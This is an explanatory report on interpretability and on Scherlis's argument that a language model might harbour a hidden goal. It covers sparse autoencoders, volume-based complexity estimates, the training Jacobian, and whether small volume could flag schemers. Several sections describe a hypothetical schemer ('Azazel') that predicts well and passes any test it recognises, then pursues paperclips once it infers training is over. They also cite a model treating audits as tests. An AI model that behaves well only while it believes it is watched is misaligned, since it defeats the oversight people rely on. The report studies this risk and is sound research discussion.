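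Most practical work tries to recover the features with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activity from a long list of directions, called latents, using only a few at a time. People can interpret many of these latents. Researchers have scaled the autoencoders up to 16 million latents for GPT-4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of Claude's were ever active. The reconstructions lose a good deal of information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that replacing GPT-4's activity with the 16-million-latent reconstruction reduced its performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

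Interpretable latents are also weaker evidence than they seem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that these methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), as reported in the survey by Shi and colleagues, found that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests.

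Another difficulty is that training rewards autoencoders for short descriptions, which need not match the network's own features. In one model, a latent for words beginning with S did not activate on "short" because a latent for that word activated instead. Anyone using the first latent as a detector would miss the word. A newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, cut the rate of such omissions on a first-letter test from 0.49 to 0.05, but its reconstructions were slightly worse. Autoencoders can also split one feature into many latents. On artificial data with only two features, a random dictionary of 1,000 latents scored better on the training objective than the best dictionary of two.

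Splitting would distort any measurement of capacity in a real network. Suppose a feature has a dimension to itself, but an autoencoder represents it as two latents that point in the same direction. The formula would then give each latent a capacity of 0.5, as though two features were sharing the dimension.

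## Hidden goals and the measured complexity of trained networks

Adversarial training can fix only the failures someone finds. A system that deliberately behaved well until training ended would be harder to catch, because it would pass any test it recognised as a test. In *Inner Misalignment in “Simulator” LLMs*, posted in January 2023, Scherlis described how a language model could become such a system.

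The post replies to Alexander, who had described language models as simulators. A simulator imitates whatever author or character would plausibly have written the text so far, and a chatbot is a simulator that training has pushed toward one character, a friendly assistant. Scherlis agreed with this but thought Alexander had ignored the danger that the simulator itself, and not just its characters, could have a hidden goal.

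### Characters and simulators

Alignment researchers distinguish two ways training can go wrong. In an outer alignment failure, the system does well on the objective that people set, but the objective was not what they wanted. In an inner alignment failure, the objective is fine and the system scores well on it in training but pursues a goal of its own. Scherlis applied both ideas to characters and to simulators, which makes four problems.

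In the example of outer misalignment in a character, a company called BrainMind wants an honest, helpful chatbot. It rewards answers that look truthful and helpful to a hurried contractor, and gets a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear. A careful observer could notice this during training, but a better objective that is also cheap to score is hard to find.

In Scherlis's example of inner misalignment in a character, a user writes a prompt saying that their friend Joe, who is uncannily good at quantum sociobotany, wrote the following solution to the "Einstein-Durkheim-Mendel conjecture". A very powerful model infers that the most likely author is a schemer who has been answering everyone's questions to earn their trust. It then writes what such a person would write, a blueprint for a paperclip factory disguised as a solution. Scherlis admits that this requires cynically assuming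 the model has learned that paperclip-obsessed sociopaths are more common than friendly polymaths.

In both stories the simulator predicts text accurately, but accurate prediction turns out not to be what people wanted, so both are also outer alignment failures for the simulator. A simpler case is a model that is asked "How do we solve world hunger?" and continues with twenty more hard questions. One commenter thought Joe was purely an outer alignment failure, because a simulator that produces schemers so easily was a bad thing to aim for.

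### The demon in the predictor

Scherlis was most worried about inner misalignment in the simulator. Suppose someone searches through computer programs for one that predicts text well. The search might find a program that simulates a demon called Azazel, tells him that he is inside a language model, shows him the text, and outputs whatever he chooses. Azazel wants ten trillion paperclips. He is a good strategist, so he predicts text as well as he can to keep the search from discarding the program. The model plays the helpful assistant or Darth Vader as required. Once people use it for every important decision, Azazel works out from their prompts that training is over and starts turning the economy into a paperclip factory.

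If stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, behaves like a search that favours simple programs, it might find Azazel. Scherlis called the danger mostly theoretical for the models of 2023, but singled it out because it might give few warning signs. Training the model to play a kind character would not remove the danger, since Azazel can play that character too.

According to a footnote in the post, a search for simple programs would find a demon because a paperclip-loving demon is easier to specify than an angel bent on doing the task. The footnote leaves the explanation for another time. It also doesn't address a commenter's objection that a program that just predicts text should be simpler than either, because it doesn't need to simulate a genius who decides to predict text for some other reason. As a possible answer, another commenter suggested that a sufficiently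 detailed simulator may need general intelligence just to pick out the right part of its simulation and put it into words, and that nobody knows what goals would come with that intelligence. If so, the simulator would already contain much of the demon's machinery.

Another objection was that training proceeds through small changes, most of which have to improve the predictions, rather than by sampling random programs and keeping the ones with low loss. A partly built demon presumably would not improve text prediction, so it is unclear how training would build the rest.

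Others doubted that language models have room for such a planner. One suggested that the models work more like a huge, fuzzy lookup table of shallow patterns, each contributing a little to the prediction. The reply was that such a model might never reach human-level ability, and that a design powerful enough to do so would pose the same danger. Another commenter gave a 75% chance that GPT-like models do not develop goal-directed planners, at least before any further training.

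In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts, its model Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. But recognising a test does not show that a model has a hidden goal.

### The volume hypothesis

After moving to EleutherAI, Scherlis worked with Nora Belrose on how much training resembles a random draw, a question similar to the commenters'. Their paper, *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025), does not cite the 2023 post, so the comparison is this report's, not Scherlis's.

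A large network can fit its training data in many ways, only some of which work on new data. The volume hypothesis is that training finds the ones that work mainly because they take up more of parameter space. A simple function leaves more parameters free to vary than a complicated one does, so more parameter settings produce it.

The strongest form of the hypothesis treats training as Bayesian sampling. The probability of ending at a particular parameter setting is then proportional to its probability under the random initialization, multiplied by e^(−loss). Two settings with the same loss therefore keep the relative probabilities they had at initialization. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. Even in a simple bowl-shaped valley, training concentrates the parameters much faster along steep directions than along gentle ones, so their distribution within the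 valley differs from the Bayesian one. They find it more plausible that a valley's volume governs how likely training is to end there.

For two regions A and B that both have low training loss, the odds split into two parts:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = log [volume of A / volume of B] + log [density in A / density in B]

Density here means how much more likely training is to end at a typical point in the region than the initial draw was to land there. If A has a million times the volume of B, training will still favour B when B's density is more than a million times higher than A's. The volume hypothesis, in the restricted form the paper gives for this equation, is that the volume term is usually larger than the density term.

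The equation also separates the objections to Azazel. If A is the set of plain predictors and B the set of schemers, whether a plain predictor is simpler affects the first term, and the objection that training does not sample random programs concerns the second. Under the strong hypothesis, the second term would be zero and the argument would depend only on the volumes, which researchers can at least try to measure.

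### Local volume

Scherlis came up with the paper's main ideas, wrote the code and ran all the experiments. The paper estimates local volume, which is the probability that randomly drawn parameters land in the region around a trained network where behaviour is nearly the same.

The authors compare networks' behaviour using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities departs from another and is zero when the two are identical. A changed network counts as nearly the same if its average divergence from the original is below 0.01 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and it can be reached from the original in a straight line without crossing that limit. Belrose suggested using KL divergence instead of the loss. KL divergence needs no correct answers to compare against, and it gives a more compact region.

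The random draw comes from the distribution used to set the network's parameters before training, usually a bell curve for each parameter. Ordinary geometric volume would often be infinite. For example, some pixels are always blank in the test images of handwritten digits, so the weights attached to them can take any value without changing the output.

Local volume also measures complexity. Picking out a region with a probability of one in 2ᵏ takes about k bits, so a network in a smaller region has a longer description.

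### Why typical samples fall short

Nobody can map a region in millions of dimensions, so the method measures its radius in random directions. For each direction, it starts at the trained network and searches for the distance at which the divergence reaches the limit. For ordinary volume in n dimensions, a direction with radius r contributes in proportion to rⁿ, and averaging over all directions gives the volume. With the bell curve, the method also weights each point between the network and the boundary by its probability.

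Because the radius is raised to the power n, a radius that is 1% longer counts for more than 10²⁰ times as much in a network of 4,810 parameters. The average is correct in principle, but it depends on extremely long radii that a random direction almost never hits.

Take an ellipsoid in 100 dimensions, with a squared radius of 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the rest. Its volume is that of a ball whose squared radius is the geometric mean of these, which is 10. A random direction has about 1/100 of its squared length along each axis, so its own radius satisfies

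1/r² ≈ ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/100 = 0.505

and r² is about 1.98, the harmonic mean. The short axes dominate because the line leaves the ellipsoid as soon as it has gone too far in any short direction. The true volume is proportional to 10⁵⁰ and the typical sample to 1.98⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. It falls short by about 35 orders of magnitude. Samples scatter around this value by only about three orders of magnitude, so taking a few thousand more would not close the gap.

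Favouring the long directions when sampling, then correcting for that bias, would help. In the example, stretching the sampled directions ten times as much along the long axes as along the short ones effectively turns the ellipsoid into a ball, so every sample gives exactly the right volume.

Finding the long directions in a real network is harder, but the Adam optimizer, a popular training algorithm, already computes some of the information needed. For each parameter, it keeps a running average of the squared gradient, where the gradient is how steeply the loss changes with that parameter. Parameters with small averages can usually change a lot without affecting behaviour. Using these averages corrects only part of the error, because the region isn't an ellipsoid and its long directions may not line up with individual parameters.

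The authors can at least tell when a correction helps, because a larger estimate is almost certainly a better one. The chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10ᵐ, so an overestimate of even 100 orders is extremely unlikely. By this standard, the Adam optimizer's averages did much better than no correction on the smallest test network. The full matrix of second derivatives contains more information but barely helped, which surprised the authors.

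### Three networks

The smallest of the three test networks had 4,810 parameters and was trained on handwritten digits. The second was a version of ConvNeXt, an image classifier, with 3.4 million parameters. The third was Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters.

For Pythia, the estimated probability of drawing the trained model at random is one in 10 to the power 360 million, or nearly 12 orders of magnitude per parameter. The paper compares this to guessing a particular atom in the observable universe correctly 4.5 million times in a row. The estimate depends on the limit for counting a network as "nearly the same" as the trained one. In the experiments, volume grew roughly as the limit to the power n/2, where n is the number of parameters, so a limit ten times stricter would lower Pythia's probability by another 15 million orders of magnitude.

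Pythia's local volume dropped quickly early in training and then declined smoothly. The authors expected this, since a network that has learned more should take more information to describe.

They trained two versions of the image classifier, an ordinary one and a "poisoned" one that was also rewarded for doing badly on a separate set of images. Both did well on the normal training data, but the poisoned network did worse on new images and ended up with a smaller local volume. For much of training its volume was the larger of the two, probably because the poisoning slowed its learning. The order reversed at around 30,000 steps, which is also when the loss on the separate set diverged strongly from the loss on ordinary new images.

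The poisoned network's volume was also smaller when the authors measured it on clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike. This is the paper's most interesting result about hidden behaviour, because the measurement detected a difference without using any input that revealed it.

But the true volumes are unknown, and all the figures are closer to lower bounds than to measurements. The method could also underestimate one network's volume more than another's. The authors therefore also report uncorrected estimates, which rank the two classifiers in the same order. They suggest checking the method against a slower one that moves through the region at random.

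### Later tests of volume

Other researchers have since found that volume explains only part of what training does. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) compared gradient training with random draws that fit the training data perfectly. They used image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1, so the number of possible networks was astronomically large but finite. Because random draws would rarely fit the data, they instead ran a random walk that flipped a few weights at a time and steered away from combinations of training and test accuracy it had already visited often. This let them estimate how many networks had each combination.

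In Pakman and colleagues' base design, a typical network that perfectly fit 30 training images of handwritten digits classified 28.5% of new images correctly, compared with 58.7% for a network trained by gradient descent. With 600 training images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. Gradient descent therefore had a large advantage that volume did not explain, though it generally shrank as the data grew. These results do not directly test the 2025 estimates, because Pakman and colleagues define the hypothesis by how much space the networks with good test performance occupy, whereas local volume describes the region around a single network. They do give some support to the commenter's objection that training is not random sampling, at least for small networks with little data.

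A network with a small volume can still generalize well. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured the volume of the region around a network in which its training loss stays low. Like Scherlis and Belrose, they found that poisoned networks had smaller regions. They then compared networks trained on 60 handwritten digits with networks trained on 60,000, using the loss on the same 60 images for both. Networks trained on 60,000 digits had smaller regions but classified about 98% of new digits correctly, compared with 68% for those trained on 60.

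In another experiment, Fan and colleagues trained a network on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock) for ten times longer than it needed to fit the training examples. Its accuracy on new sums rose sharply while its region kept shrinking. Earlier research suggests that such networks end up with a simple general method. If so, a small region does not necessarily mean a complex function. The measure Fan and colleagues used differs from local volume, but their result is a reason to be cautious about treating either as a measure of complexity.

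### The training Jacobian

*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) examines how a network's final parameters depend on its initial ones. One could nudge one initial parameter slightly, train again, and record how much every final parameter changes. Doing this for all 4,810 parameters of a small digit classifier gives a square table of rates of change, called the training Jacobian. The table determines a set of perpendicular directions along which training stretches or shrinks a nudge, and by how much.

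Training magnified the nudge along about 500 directions, sometimes by orders of magnitude, and partly cancelled it along about 750. Along about 3,000 directions, called the bulk, training multiplied the nudge by a factor extremely close to one, leaving it almost unchanged.

Moving the trained network along the bulk had almost no effect on its answers for ordinary test digits, which explains why training leaves those directions unchanged. The effect was much larger for images of random noise or with inverted colours. Training made no progress when restricted to the bulk, but worked about as well as usual when restricted to the remaining directions. The bulk was similar across networks with different random starts and in a network trained on shuffled labels, but training on pure noise produced hardly any bulk. The bulk therefore seems to come mostly from the structure of the images rather than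 the task.

So two networks can agree on everything that resembles their training data and still differ on strange inputs because they started from different points. This is very different from Azazel, whose behaviour after training would follow a plan. But even without a plan, good behaviour in training leaves some behaviour elsewhere undetermined.

Scherlis and Belrose later proposed using the Jacobian to estimate the volume of initial settings that training turns into a given behaviour. This volume would be almost exactly the probability that training produces the behaviour, so it would cover both terms of the earlier equation, while local volume covers only the first. The method is difficult to apply because the Jacobian is so large. For a network of 61,706 parameters it has 3.8 billion entries, and computing the stretching factors took hundreds of days of processor time. For Pythia 31M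 it would have nearly a quadrillion entries.

### Looking for schemers by volume

On hidden goals, the 2025 paper expresses only the hope that its estimators can "eventually be useful" for detecting backdoors, scheming or other unwanted behaviour. The poisoned classifier is an encouraging start, but it had learned to make mistakes on certain images, which is much simpler than having a goal and concealing it. The experiment also had an ordinary version of the same network for comparison. Someone auditing a single language model would have no version known to be free of scheming, and might not be able to tell whether a small volume came from scheming or from having learned more.

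This hope is also in some tension with the argument of the 2023 post. Looking for schemers by their small volume assumes that scheming adds complexity, but Azazel was supposed to turn up because he was simple. If that is right, his region could be at least as large as an honest predictor's. The method should work best on a schemer that is an ordinary predictor with extra machinery for hiding a goal. If the volume hypothesis is true, training would also be least likely to find that kind of schemer.
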